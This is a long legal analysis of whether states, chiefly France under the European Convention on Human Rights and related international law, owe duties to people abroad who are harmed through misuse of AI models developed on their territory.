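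A state's failure to act can breach its duties to a person abroad if it already has responsibility for that person. In *Veronica Ciobanu v. the Republic of Moldova* (2021), a Moldovan child drowned at a summer camp in Romania. Moldova's youth ministry had organised the stay and appointed three officials to look after the group, so the Court found that the child was within Moldova's jurisdiction. The Court could then examine Moldova's alleged failure to protect the child as it would any other such claim.

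*Rantsev v. Cyprus and Russia* (2010) comes closer to recognising a duty on the state where a danger originates. Oxana Rantseva, a Russian woman, died in Cyprus after apparently being trafficked. The Court held that it could examine what Russia might have done on its own territory to protect her, because the trafficking had begun there. It found that Russia should at least have investigated who recruited her. But Rantseva was still in Russia when the recruiters found her, whereas the patient in São Paulo may never have set foot in France.

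Failing to regulate a company is further from the usual exceptions than either of these cases. The European Court of Human Rights' *Article 1* lists 32 rulings on jurisdiction and related questions from February 2020 to January 2025. Of these, only *Duarte Agostinho*, about greenhouse gas emissions, directly concerns a state's failure to control dangerous activities at home that harm people abroad, and the applicants lost on that point.

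The judgment in *A.R. and Others v. Poland* (24 November 2026) suggests that the Court is not about to extend states' duties abroad more readily. The case concerned people who had tried to enter Poland from Belarus away from official crossing points. According to *A Passive Trap* (Zaruchas, 2026), the Grand Chamber held that Polish guards who prevented them from crossing had not exercised jurisdiction over them, because the guards' conduct was passive and did not involve coercion. Four judges dissented.

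In *A.R. and Others v. Poland, H.M.M. and Others v. Latvia* (2026), the European Court of Human Rights did find that Poland had violated the rights of one applicant, whom it had removed to Belarus on 20 October 2021 despite an order from the Court. The contrast with the people Poland kept out does not help victims of an AI model. Polish guards stood in front of those people and knew exactly whom they were affecting. If that was too passive to extend Poland's duties to them, a regulator in Paris who leaves a company alone is likely to seem even more passive.

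### A state's own agents using a model

The exceptions apply much more readily when a state uses AI itself. For example, French agents might target a journalist in São Paulo. The table assumes that she can prove what they did.

| What French agents do | Closest case | Is she within France's jurisdiction? |
|---|---|---|
| Use a model in Paris to search her intercepted emails | *Wieder and Guarnieri* | Yes, for her right to privacy |
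| Use a model to break into her phone from a server in France | *A.L. and E.J.* | Yes, for her right to privacy |
| Use a model to find her, then seize her in São Paulo | *Öcalan* | Yes, from the moment they seize her |
| Use a model to sabotage her insulin pump and kill her | *Carter* | Probably |
| Use a model to shut down the city's power, and she dies in hospital | *Banković* | Probably not |
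| Refuse her a visa because a model recommended it | *M.N.* | No, unless she already has close family or a private life in France |

The insulin pump case is the hardest of these. Litvinenko's killers were physically near him, while an agent at a keyboard in Paris would be 9,000 kilometres from the victim, which the Court could treat as too far to be "proximate". But the agent would have chosen one person, planned her death and taken control of the device that kept her alive. It would be odd if France could avoid the Convention by killing people remotely. The Court has also found state agent authority and control outside Europe several times, so her being in Brazil would not rule out jurisdiction.

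An attack on the power supply is more like the bombing of Belgrade, because the agents would not have targeted anyone in particular. The Ukraine judgment would support a victim's claim only if the attack were part of an organised campaign to take control of territory.

Jurisdiction would be hard to prove in most of these cases. The Court requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, although it can draw inferences from the evidence. Litvinenko's family could rely on a British public inquiry. A model that selects its own route into a device might leave no evidence linking the intrusion to a French agency, and the agency would be unlikely to volunteer its records to the journalist.

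France could not avoid responsibility by hiring a company to do the work. In *Mansouri v. Italy* (2025) the captain of an Italian cruise ship took a Tunisian man back to Tunis after border police had refused him entry. The captain worked for a private company, but Italian law gave him public powers for this task, so his actions counted as Italy's. In the Ukraine case the Court treated separatists as part of the Russian state because they depended on it completely. A company that attacks targets on a government's orders could be in a similar position, but one that merely has a licence and pays its taxes is not.

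### A private developer's model causing the harm

Suppose that criminals with no connection to France use a Parisian company's model to attack a hospital in São Paulo, and a patient dies. France has no troops in Brazil, so it has no effective control over the area. No French agent had power over the patient, and the developer was not acting for the state. The patient's death may be a consequence of French policy, but *Banković* and *M.N.* both held that such consequences are not enough to establish jurisdiction.

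The narrower links might still help the family after the death. If one of the attackers had fled to France and France refused to extradite him, that could be a special feature that requires France to investigate properly, as the suspects' flight was in *Güzelyurtlu*. If French prosecutors opened a case on their own initiative, the family could argue that this also created a link. *Hanan* would help France less here than in a military case, because the Court's main worry in *Hanan* was about investigations into operations abroad.

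The family could also sue the developer in a French court and rely on *Marković* to insist on a fair hearing under Article 6. The outcome would depend on French law. A judge might find that the company had broken no rule that protected hospitals in Brazil, and Article 6 would not create one.

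## Does a state with an AI developer on its own soil owe anything to people abroad?

Under the European Convention on Human Rights, France ordinarily has no duty to protect people in Brazil, Kenya or even Portugal from an AI model built in Paris. If someone there dies, France may owe the relatives a narrower duty, such as a fair hearing if they sue in France.

The leading authority is *Duarte Agostinho and Others v. Portugal and 32 Others* (2024), a climate change case in the European Court of Human Rights. People in one country complained that other countries had failed to control harmful private activities on their own soil. The family in São Paulo would make much the same complaint about France.

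### Six young people against 33 states

In the summer of 2017, forest fires in Portugal killed more than sixty people within an hour's drive of the home of Cláudia, Martim and Mariana Duarte Agostinho. In 2020 the three of them and three other young Portuguese went to the European Court of Human Rights. They argued that climate change was making fires and heatwaves worse, and that 33 states, including their own, shared the blame. (They later dropped Ukraine from the case because of the war.)

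They complained about emissions from each country's own territory. They also objected to states exporting fossil fuels, importing goods whose production had caused emissions, and allowing companies to extract fossil fuels overseas or finance the extraction.

All six applicants lived in Portugal, so Portugal had jurisdiction over them. They accepted that no established exception to territorial jurisdiction covered the other states, and they asked the Court to recognise a new one.

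Cláudia Duarte Agostinho and her fellow applicants proposed that a state should have jurisdiction over people abroad if it controls their *Convention interests*, the things those rights protect, such as life, health and home. Germany, for example, had no power over Duarte Agostinho herself, but it helped to determine how safe she would be at home by deciding how much its power stations could emit.

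Besides causation, the applicants argued that the states had foreseen the harm for decades, that it would last, that its sources were under the states' control and that Portugal could not protect them by itself. According to figures they submitted, Portugal produced 0.14% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions in 2018. They also tried to keep the new rule narrow by confining it to people inside the Convention states and to a duty to limit emissions.

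The governments answered that a rule based on control over the source of a danger restated the cause-and-effect argument from *Banković*. They also doubted that it would help, since together they produced less than 15% of global emissions. The Dutch government warned that such a rule would be hard to confine to climate change, and it was right, because the rule would cover an AI laboratory as easily as a power station.

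The 15% argument would be weaker in an AI case. If criminals use a hosted model that only one company in Paris runs, France has power over the entire source.

### Why the Court refused

The European Court of Human Rights accepted much of the applicants' case but held that it did not justify creating a new ground for jurisdiction. The Court agreed that states have ultimate control over the activities on their territory that produce emissions, and that these emissions have some causal connection with harm to people elsewhere. It noted that those people are "outside the remit of that State's democratic process", so they cannot vote for stricter rules. It also called climate change a truly existential problem for humankind.

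The Court's main reason was that a state must control the person, and control over her interests is not enough. It relied on its rulings about the Syrian visa applicants (*M.N.*) and the French women in Syrian camps (*H.F.*), where neither a decision affecting people abroad nor the ability to help them had been enough.

The Court did not apply its own cases on intentional killings by state agents, such as the poisoning of Alexander Litvinenko in London. A critic could fairly ask why power over a man's life gives a state human rights duties toward him when its agents poison him, but not when a ministry lets a company endanger him. The Court did not explain the difference, which is presumably that Russia chose Litvinenko as its victim.

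The seriousness of climate change did not help the applicants either. They seemed to argue that such a grave threat must give states positive obligations towards everyone it harms, and that jurisdiction followed from those obligations. The Court disagreed because jurisdiction must be established before any obligations arise. It followed *Abdul Wahab Khan* in holding that the gravity of a threat does not create jurisdiction, so even proof that AI threatened human extinction would not bring someone in Kenya within France's jurisdiction.

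The judges also worried about how far the new rule would extend. Climate change affects almost everyone, so almost anyone in the world could bring a complaint against any Convention state. They thought that limiting the rule to Europe would be artificial, and that governments would face an "untenable level of uncertainty". They did not want to turn the Convention into a global climate treaty.

The decision was unanimous. The complaint against Portugal failed as well, because the applicants had not gone to the Portuguese courts first.

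### Power over the source, but not over the victim

In Verfassungsblog's *States’ Extraterritorial Jurisdiction for Climate-Related Impacts* (2024), Armando Rocha calls it odd that a state can control the source of the harm and be responsible for it under general international law, yet owe the victims nothing under the Convention because it does not control them. He guesses that the judges feared applications from almost eight billion people, or having to apply the same rule to armed force and cyber operations.

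This criticism is persuasive as a matter of fairness. The natural reason for requiring control is that a state should not answer for things it cannot influence. But to prevent harm from a factory or an AI laboratory, a state needs power over the factory or laboratory. Physical control over a potential victim from Kenya, for example, would not help France make a model safer.

Corina Heri, in Verfassungsblog's *On the Duarte Agostinho Decision* (2024), thinks the outcome was predictable but not inevitable. The Court normally leaves hopeless cases to a single judge or a small committee, and it had already disposed of three climate cases that way. On the same day, in *KlimaSeniorinnen*, it also showed that it was willing to invent special rules for climate cases. Heri suggests it might have found a procedure for admitting these applicants without inviting many more. Marko Milanovic, an international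 lawyer whom she quotes, thought the applicants were "bound to fail" and that the case could be counterproductive. The loss has made it harder to bring the same argument about AI.

Rocha also offers a gentler reading of the decision, in which a state may still have a duty under the Convention not to harm people abroad, which national courts can enforce although the Court in Strasbourg will not. This is hard to reconcile with the text. The Court found no support for the idea that a state must apply the Convention to people outside its jurisdiction, which concerns what states owe and not just who can complain. French judges could still give people abroad more protection than the Convention requires.

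### Is there really no gap?

The applicants argued that they had no other way to hold the other states to account. The European Court of Human Rights replied that there was "no risk of a vacuum", because each state must deal with its own share of climate change whatever other states do. The judges did not say to whom each state answers for its share, but since they had excluded people abroad, they can only have meant people at home.

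This reply is reasonable for greenhouse gases. A tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in France warms France and Portugal alike, so if people in France force their government to cut emissions, people in Portugal benefit without bringing a case.

A state's duty to protect its own population can also protect people abroad from some of the worst AI dangers. If a model could help somebody start a pandemic, people in France would be among the victims. France must therefore address the risk for their sake, and a safer model would protect everyone else too. But France could also meet part of its duty by stockpiling vaccines for its own population, and nobody abroad could challenge that at the European Court of Human Rights.

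The reply fails when only people abroad are in danger. Suppose a Paris company gives users in the EU a restricted chatbot, to comply with the AI Act, and sells a less restricted version in Africa. Or suppose it trains the chatbot to respond safely to suicidal teenagers who write in French, but never checks how it responds to those who write in Swahili. If only teenagers in Kenya die, there is no victim within France's jurisdiction. A French campaign group could not easily bring the case for them. As Heri points out, *KlimaSeniorinnen* requires an association's members, as well as the association, to have a link with the state they are complaining about.

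The gap is wider for AI because few countries have leading developers. All the states in the climate case produced emissions, so the applicants' own government controlled at least a small part of the problem. Portugal has none of the leading AI developers. If a French model contributes to a death in Porto, Portugal can answer for its hospitals but has no developer to regulate. The developer is in France, which owes human rights duties only to people in France.

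The Court also pointed to the United Nations climate process, in which states can address each other's responsibilities. International talks about AI are much younger and have produced nothing on that scale.

### A few identifiable companies

The best argument for a victim abroad comes from paragraph 207 of the *Duarte Agostinho* decision. The Court observed that greenhouse gases do not come only from specific activities that could be labelled dangerous, and that they generally cannot be traced to particular installations. They come from industry, energy, transport, housing, construction and farming, which the Court called basic human activities. It added that the harm reaches people through a complex and unpredictable chain of effects, which makes it hard to tell how much each source contributed.

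Advanced AI models differ from emissions in several of these respects. They come from a few well-known companies. France could supervise Mistral without regulating how people heat their homes or run their farms. A duty to test the strongest models, protect them from theft and fix dangerous faults before release would be fairly predictable, which would address part of the Court's concern about uncertainty. If attackers used a hosted model, the developer's logs might record exactly what it did for them, whereas nobody can trace a death in a heatwave to one country's power stations.

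Paragraph 207 also arguably leaves open whether Hungarians could have brought a complaint against Romania after the cyanide spill at the Baia Mare gold plant. An AI laboratory is more like that plant than like a whole country's traffic.

Even so, the argument would probably fail. The Court rejected control over interests before it discussed where emissions come from, which it introduced only as something "also important to note". Knowing which company built a model also does not give France control over the person the model harms.

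Identifying the developer reduces the number of states that a victim could complain about, but the Court was mainly worried about how many people could complain. A popular model has users all over the world, and its misuse can hurt people who have never used it. The causal chain between the laboratory and a death may also be complicated, since it can include criminals, badly protected hospitals and other companies' models.

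An older case shows that a single known source of harm on a state's territory is not enough to bring people abroad within its jurisdiction. In September 2005 the Danish newspaper *Jyllands-Posten* published twelve cartoons, most of them caricatures of the Prophet Muhammad, which publications in other countries reproduced. Danish prosecutors decided not to bring charges. Mohammed Ben El Mahi, who lived in Morocco, and two Moroccan associations complained that Denmark had permitted the publication and had discriminated against them as Muslims. In *Ben El Mahi and Others v. Denmark* (2006), the European Court of Human Rights found no jurisdictional link between them and Denmark, so it never considered whether Denmark should have acted.

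The case closely resembles the release of an open-weight model. In both, a private company publishes something in a Convention state, the authorities allow it, others copy it, and people on another continent complain about the result. The decision is an imperfect precedent, because the Court dealt with the applicants' situation in one short paragraph and nobody had claimed that Denmark endangered their lives. But after *Duarte Agostinho*, a more serious harm would not create the missing jurisdictional link.

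The European Network of National Human Rights Institutions, which supported the climate applicants, suggested a narrower duty than they sought. It could extend only to people in other Convention states, and perhaps require only procedural steps such as assessing the effects of emissions. For AI, this might mean that France had to consider people in Portugal before it allowed the release of a dangerous model, without having to guarantee their safety. That rule would be workable, but the Court rejected the regional limit, and under its case law it can tailor a person's rights only once she has a jurisdictional link to the state.

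### Counting what happens abroad for the sake of people at home

The ten Barents Sea licences that Norway's Supreme Court had upheld also led to a case in Strasbourg. Two environmental organisations and six young people, all based in Norway, complained that the country had not properly assessed the climate effects, including emissions from burning Norwegian fuel abroad.

In *Case of Greenpeace Nordic and Others v. Norway* (2025), the European Court of Human Rights applied the right to respect for private and family life to climate change. It held that before a state authorises an activity that could expose people to serious climate harm, it must carry out a timely and comprehensive assessment based on the best available science. For oil and gas production, the assessment must include the emissions from fuel burned abroad.

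The Court agreed that Norway's assessment had been incomplete, but Norway still won because a company that finds oil needs another approval before extracting it, and the government had given an assurance that it would assess the emissions then. Heri and Jamali (2025), in *Fossil Fuel Litigation Goes to Strasbourg*, welcome the finding that exporting states cannot ignore the climate effects of their fuel just because somebody else burns it, but criticise the Court for letting Norway postpone the full assessment until companies are ready to extract the oil.

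The Court described Norway's obligation as one to protect people within its jurisdiction, so it should not be read as a duty to people abroad. Emissions from Norwegian gas burned in Germany are relevant to that obligation because they also contribute to warming in Norway.

By analogy, France might have to consider foreign users of a French model, but not foreign victims. If criminals in another country could use the model against the hospital in Lyon, an assessment that covered only French customers would be inadequate. The assessment would not have to include patients in Nairobi whom the same criminals might kill.

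Timing would matter even more than it did in Norway. According to the European Court of Human Rights, a state must consult the public while all options are still open and it can realistically prevent the pollution at source. For an open-weight model, the consultation has to come before publication, because nobody can correct a mistake afterwards. For an internal model, it may have to come before testing, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed.

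France could object that the judgment concerns activities a state authorises, and that no French or EU authority has to approve a model before its release. The Court has not addressed that objection. It would be awkward for France to make, because a state's duty to regulate dangerous activities includes licensing them, and France would be relying on the absence of a licence to avoid an assessment.

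### One model, three deaths

Suppose a company in Paris is about to release a hosted model. In March, a French government agency tests it and finds that it can break into a program that many intensive care units use to set drug doses. The agency files its report and tells nobody. In October, criminals outside Europe use the model to change the doses at hospitals in Lyon, Porto and Nairobi, and a woman dies in each city.

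| Where she died | What France owed her before the attack | What France owes her relatives afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Lyon | Adequate rules, supervision of the developer and practical steps against a known danger | A proper investigation, and a fair hearing if they sue |
| Porto | Ordinarily nothing | A fair hearing if they sue in France; a proper investigation if France opens one or special features require it |
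| Nairobi | Ordinarily nothing | The same as for Porto |

The family in Lyon has a very strong case. France had a specific warning, as Turkey did about the methane in the rubbish tip, and it had power over the developer. A phone call to the developer, the maker of the dosing program or the hospitals might have been enough.

The family in Porto can complain about Portugal, but Portugal did not know about the report and probably did nothing wrong if its hospitals had sensible security. France knew about the report but owed the woman nothing. Her EU citizenship would not change this, because the European Court of Human Rights rejected that argument from the Portuguese applicants. Each state has answered for its own share, yet no state is responsible to her family, which looks very much like a vacuum. The family in Nairobi is even worse off, because it cannot bring a case against Kenya in Strasbourg.

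If France had done its duty to the woman in Lyon by getting the company to fix the model, it might have saved all three women. But the other two would have survived only because the model also endangered someone in France. If no French hospital had used the dosing program, the agency could have filed away the same report without endangering anyone to whom France owed protection. Instead of getting the model fixed, the agency could also have warned only the hospitals in France. Other law may require France to warn Portugal or Kenya, but the Convention ordinarily does not.

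After the deaths, the three families' legal positions are more similar. France must investigate the death in Lyon whether or not the family asks. Prosecutors in Paris might well open a single case about the misuse of the model. If it covered all three deaths, the families in Porto and Nairobi could argue that it created a jurisdictional link with France, and that France owed them a proper investigation too. Unfortunately, the risk of that argument also gives prosecutors a reason to limit the case to Lyon.

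If the prosecutors did that, the families could try to rely on special features. The developer's logs and the agency's report are in France, so investigators elsewhere cannot find out what happened without French help. That resembles Cyprus's position in *Güzelyurtlu*, although the Court has not applied that case's reasoning to a private company's records. The Court also held in *Güzelyurtlu* that Convention states may have to cooperate in investigating a killing, and it faulted Turkey for not doing so. This would help Portuguese investigators, but Kenyan investigators would have to rely on other agreements with France.

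The families could also sue the company or the French state in a French court. In *Duarte Agostinho*, the European Court of Human Rights did not decide whether suing in another state could create a wider jurisdictional link with that state, because the applicants had not tried it. An argument for such a link is unlikely to succeed, though. In *Abdul Wahab Khan*, a man in Pakistan had gone to a British tribunal to challenge the loss of his right to live in Britain. The Court held that this did not bring him within British jurisdiction for the ill-treatment he feared in Pakistan.

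The families abroad may therefore gain most from the case in Lyon. If the Lyon family won in Strasbourg, France would have to correct whatever had allowed its agency to file such a report without telling anyone. The families in Porto and Nairobi would get no compensation from the judgment, but the next warning might reach the developer in time.

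## Does any other law bind the country where the developer is based?

The European Convention on Human Rights does not bind the United States or China, but other international law does. Every state must take reasonable care that activities on its territory do not seriously harm other countries, and the United States has joined a UN treaty that protects the right to life. Governments disagree about whether these rules cover harm done through computers, and a family harmed in Lyon could not take the United States or China to an international court.

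Much of the same law binds France, so it also matters to the families in São Paulo, Porto and Nairobi, whom the European Convention ordinarily does not protect from a model built in Paris.

### Which treaties the two countries have joined

| Treaty | United States | China | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Convention on Human Rights | Signed in 1977, never ratified | Cannot join | Cannot join |
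| International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights | Party since 1992 | Signed in 1998, never ratified | Party since 1980 |
| Convention on the Rights of the Child | Signed in 1995, never ratified | Party since 1992 | Party since 1990 |

A state that has signed a treaty without ratifying it must avoid defeating the treaty's purpose, but it doesn't have to carry out the treaty's duties. Committees of independent experts monitor the two UN treaties in the table and can consider complaints from individuals, but only against states that have agreed to this. France has agreed under both treaties, while the United States and China have agreed under neither.

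People can complain about the United States to the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, which applies an older declaration of rights to every member of the Organization of American States. The Commission can only make recommendations, and the US government does not regard the declaration as binding. In 2005 Sheila Watt-Cloutier, a Canadian Inuit leader, petitioned the Commission about the damage American greenhouse gas emissions were doing to Inuit in Canada and the United States. The Commission declined to process the petition, saying that it contained too little information to suggest a violation.

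### Control over the source of the harm

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which applies the American Convention, has adopted something close to the rule that the young Portuguese applicants wanted in *Duarte Agostinho*. Colombia asked the court about large infrastructure projects that could damage the Caribbean environment across borders. In Advisory Opinion OC-23/17 (2017), the court answered that people abroad can be within the jurisdiction of the state where the harm begins if that state has effective control over the activity and the activity caused significant damage that violated their rights. Armando Rocha explains on Verfassungsblog that control over either the source or the victim is enough.

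If this test applied to AI, France could have jurisdiction over the patient in São Paulo because it can regulate the developer in Paris. But the Inter-American Court of Human Rights stresses in its summary of the opinion that jurisdiction outside a state's territory is exceptional and must be analyzed restrictively.

The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child used much the same test in *Sacchi and Others v. Argentina and Others* (2021). Sixteen children complained that Argentina, Brazil, France, Germany and Turkey were doing too little about climate change. The Committee found that children abroad could be within these states' jurisdiction, because the states controlled the sources of the emissions and could foresee the harm. It then rejected the complaints because the children had not gone to the national courts first.

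France, Germany and Turkey are also Convention states, so they now face two conflicting accounts of what they owe to children abroad. In *Duarte Agostinho*, the European Court of Human Rights considered the Inter-American opinion and *Sacchi* but declined to follow them, saying in one sentence that they rested on a different notion of jurisdiction, which its own case law had not recognised.

*Sacchi* may matter more for China, which is a party to the Convention on the Rights of the Child. On the Committee's reading, China could have obligations to a child in Lyon harmed by a Chinese model. But the child could not bring a complaint against China. The Committee could raise the matter only when it next reviewed China's record, and China could reject the Committee's reading, which is not binding.

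In 2025 the Inter-American Court issued another opinion, OC-32/25, answering questions from Chile and Colombia about the climate emergency. It recognised a right to a healthy climate and called for "enhanced" due diligence because the danger is so grave. States must use the best available science, keep monitoring the risks and supervise companies closely. A lawyer could argue by analogy that a comparably grave danger from AI calls for the same level of care, but both opinions are about the environment.

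An advisory opinion does not bind a state in the way a judgment against it does, but the Inter-American Court expects national authorities in the countries that have joined the American Convention to follow its opinions. Most of these countries are in Latin America, and none of the leading AI developers is based in any of them.

### Harm to life that a state can foresee

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights is more promising, because the United States and all 46 Convention states are parties to it. Article 6 protects the right to life. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, interpreted that article in General Comment No. 36 (2018).

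According to the Committee, a state has jurisdiction over everyone whose enjoyment of the right to life is within its power or effective control. This includes people abroad if the state's activities affect their right to life in a "direct and reasonably foreseeable manner". The Committee also says that states must take appropriate measures about activities on their territory, expressly including those of companies, that have such an effect on people elsewhere. On this reading, the United States would have to regulate a Californian developer partly to protect patients in Lyon.

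The Committee applied this reading in *A.S. and Others v. Italy*, published in 2021. The case concerned a boat carrying migrants that sank in October 2013 in the part of the Mediterranean where Malta was responsible for rescues, killing more than 200 people. The passengers had called the rescue centre in Rome for help, and an Italian navy ship was nearby. The Committee held that the passengers had been within Italy's jurisdiction and that Italy had failed to protect their lives. The European Court of Human Rights took a much narrower view of jurisdiction in *S.S. and Others v. Italy*, which concerned a similar rescue in 2017.

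The Committee has decided less about companies. In *Yassin and Others v. Canada* (2017), Palestinians complained about two Canadian companies that were building homes for Israeli settlers in the West Bank. The Committee accepted that a state may sometimes have to stop companies under its jurisdiction from harming people's rights abroad, but it rejected the complaint because the applicants had not shown a close enough connection between Canada's duties, what the companies did and the harm. Complaints about AI misuse would often face the same problem, because criminals who use the AI, rather than its developer, usually harm the victim directly.

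The Covenant binds the United States, but General Comment No. 36 does not, and the US government rejects this part of it. Under Article 2, each state owes the Covenant's rights to individuals "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction". The United States reads "and" literally, to mean that a person must meet both conditions. Eleanor Roosevelt, who represented the country in the negotiations, proposed the reference to territory in 1950 so that the treaty would not oblige the United States to legislate for people in occupied Germany, Austria and Japan.

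In 2010 Harold Koh, then the State Department's legal adviser, concluded in an internal memo that this was not the best reading. The government nevertheless repeated that reading to the Committee in 2014 and objected to the draft of General Comment No. 36 in 2017. The International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, held in 2004 that the Covenant also covers what a state does in exercising its jurisdiction abroad. But that case was about Israel's conduct in territory it occupied, which is very different from failing to regulate a software company.

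General Comment No. 36 could be more useful against France. After trying the French courts, the family in São Paulo could complain to the Human Rights Committee instead of the European Court of Human Rights. They would have to choose carefully, because France doesn't let the Committee consider a matter that another international body has already examined. If a French agency had tested the model and found that it could break into hospital equipment, the harm would at least have been foreseeable. France would still dispute that the harm was direct, and if it lost, it could refuse to follow the Committee's conclusions. (The United Kingdom has not accepted individual complaints under the Covenant, so this option would not exist for a model built in London.)

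### The no-harm rule

Customary international law consists of rules that states follow because they regard them as binding. These rules apply without a treaty, so they can bind the United States and China. One of them, the *no-harm rule*, requires a state to prevent activities on its territory from causing significant harm to other states.

The rule's best-known origin is a dispute in which the United States was the injured party. Sulphur dioxide fumes from a private company's smelter at Trail in British Columbia, a few kilometres from the border, damaged farms and forests in Washington State. The two governments agreed to arbitration, and in 1941 the tribunal held that no state may let its territory be used in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state. It held Canada responsible for the company's conduct and ordered controls on how the smelter operated. A European government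 might want roughly the same outcome for a laboratory in California.

In the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), the International Court of Justice stated the duty more broadly, holding that a state must not knowingly allow others to use its territory for acts that violate another state's rights. Two British warships had struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than forty sailors had died. Nobody proved who had laid the mines, but the court concluded that Albania must have known about them and should have warned the ships. It also let the United Kingdom rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, because Albania controlled the territory where any direct proof would be found. A European government without access to a developer's logs could ask to rely on circumstantial evidence in the same way.

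The duty requires *due diligence*, meaning that the state must make a proper effort but doesn't have to succeed. The effort required depends on how serious the risk is, what the state knows and what it can do. The United States would have trouble arguing that it couldn't act, since one government directive was enough to make Anthropic shut off two of its models.

The International Court of Justice applied the no-harm rule to climate change in an advisory opinion of 23 July 2025. It held unanimously that states have a customary duty to prevent significant harm to the climate and that the standard of care is stringent. A state can violate this duty by failing to regulate private companies. The court also found that causation can be established even when many states contribute to the harm, although a state claiming compensation must still show a sufficiently direct and certain causal link. The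 opinion is not binding, but the customary law it describes binds even states that have left the climate treaties.

The opinion would help France more than it would help the patient's family, because the no-harm rule is mainly a duty between states. The court left each human rights treaty's reach across borders to the terms of that treaty. It did not overrule *Duarte Agostinho* and had no power to do so.

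### Does the rule cover digital harm?

The environmental version of the no-harm rule fits some AI dangers better than others. In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body that drafts and clarifies international law, adopted articles on preventing cross-border harm from hazardous activities. The articles cover activities that risk causing such harm "through their physical consequences". A low probability of disastrous harm is enough to meet their definition of risk, which suits warnings about advanced AI.

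If a model helped somebody make a virus that spread across a border, the consequences would clearly be physical. If criminals used a model to shut down a hospital's computers and a patient died, the death would be physical, but only data would have crossed the border. The articles were written with factories and dams in mind, and it is uncertain whether a court would extend them that far.

The broader rule from *Corfu Channel* doesn't depend on pollution, so it may be a better basis for a claim about a cyberattack. France and the Netherlands think it requires states to act against harmful cyber operations from their territory. The United Kingdom doubts that customary law includes such a specific duty, and the United States said in 2021 that it had not found enough support for a general duty of due diligence. All four states have accepted a UN norm that states should not knowingly let others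 use their territory for wrongful acts against computer systems, but that norm is voluntary.

Even if the rule applies, it works much better for a hosted model than for an open-weight one. Suppose France tells the US government that criminals are using a Californian company's servers to attack French hospitals. The government now knows of the danger, the servers are on its territory and the company can suspend the accounts. If the government did nothing for a month, France would have a good argument. When criminals in a third country run downloaded copies of a Chinese model, the attack does not come from Chinese territory. France would have to argue that China should have prevented the model's release months earlier because of what strangers might do with it. An internal model falls in between. The July break-in at Hugging Face began in the United States, but the US government can't have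 knowingly allowed something that OpenAI had not noticed.

### Who could enforce the rule?

A state harmed by another state can protest, negotiate or take countermeasures, which means suspending some of its own obligations until the other state complies. It can go to the International Court of Justice only if both states have accepted the court's jurisdiction. The United States ended its general acceptance in 1986, after Nicaragua sued it, and China has not accepted the court's general jurisdiction since 1972. France withdrew its acceptance in 1974, during a dispute about its nuclear tests in the Pacific. The Trail tribunal could order controls at the smelter only because Canada had agreed to the arbitration.

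The International Court of Justice can give an advisory opinion without the consent of the states it concerns. Vanuatu, a small Pacific island country, led the campaign that persuaded the UN General Assembly to request one on climate change, and a group of states could try the same with AI. The opinion might settle whether due diligence applies to AI models. It would not compel any state to regulate them, and a cautious opinion could leave the states that requested it worse off.

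The United States allows other states to bring complaints against it under the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights if they accept such complaints themselves, as Germany does. Governments have shown almost no interest in using this procedure. It ends in an attempt at conciliation, where the United States would begin by repeating its position that the Covenant does not protect people in Germany.

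### The case for a worldwide duty to regulate AI

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, law professors at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, argue that international law already requires states to regulate AI that might wipe out humanity. They begin with the right to life, which they regard as part of customary law and therefore binding on states that have not joined the relevant treaties.

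Druzin and colleagues then argue that the threat does not have to be certain or close. They rely on the precautionary principle, which they consider a general principle of international law, and on General Comment No. 36, under which a state can violate the right to life even if nobody dies. They note that in *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), the Human Rights Committee considered threats from rising seas that were ten to fifteen years away. They take their list of what states must do from the European Court of Human Rights' list for dangerous activities, which starts with licensing and supervision.

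They also discuss a stronger version of the precautionary principle that would require a developer to prove its model was safe before putting it on the market. They reason that the developer has most of the information about the danger. They concede that this version lacks sufficient international support. The International Court of Justice declined to reverse the burden of proof in a 2010 case about pulp mills on the river between Argentina and Uruguay.

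Druzin and colleagues cite Cass Sunstein in reply to critics of precaution, who argue that regulators should wait until they know more because the benefits of AI are certain while the threat of extinction is speculative. Sunstein, an American legal scholar, is a well-known critic of the precautionary principle, but he accepts a large margin of safety where a risk is catastrophic and nobody can assign it a probability. This is a good answer to the claim that uncertainty justifies doing nothing. It doesn't establish which rules a government should adopt, and Druzin and colleagues leave that question to others.

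The article's weakest step is extending the duty across borders. It relies mainly on OC-23/17, and says that the opinion's principle "clearly" applies to any threat to life that begins on a state's territory, including AI. But in that opinion the Inter-American Court was answering a question about environmental damage, under a treaty that binds neither the United States nor China, and it treated jurisdiction abroad as exceptional. The article does not mention *Duarte Agostinho*, which matters far more than OC-23/17 for a developer in Paris or London. In that case, a year before the article, the European Court of Human Rights considered the same opinion and refused to follow it.

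Customary international law does not supply the missing duty, because even if every state must respect the right to life, it does not follow that every state owes that right to everyone in the world. A customary rule needs broad support from states, but two regional courts disagree on this point and the country with the most developers objects. The article cites the passage about companies in General Comment No. 36 only in a footnote, but that passage would have been a better foundation because it covers all threats to life and interprets a treaty that the United States has ratified.

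However, the article hardly needs to extend the duty across borders to cover the danger it is about. An AI that killed everyone would kill Americans too, and even on its own narrow reading of the Covenant, the United States must protect the right to life of people on its territory. Extending the duty matters for smaller disasters that strike only abroad, such as a model disabling hospitals in Nairobi, but the argument is weakest in those cases.

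### The Framework Convention on AI

States could settle some of these questions by treaty, and the Council of Europe has written one that countries outside Europe can join. The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. It requires each party to adopt measures for assessing and reducing AI's risks to human rights, to make remedies available, and to consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban.

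The treaty applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For all other companies, each party must "address risks and impacts" either by applying the treaty's main principles to them, as Norway has chosen to do, or by taking "other appropriate measures", as Ukraine has. According to Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, the EU has said it will apply the principles through its AI Act to companies that sell, supply or use AI systems in the EU. A Paris company that sold a dangerous chatbot only in Africa could therefore fall outside the EU's promise.

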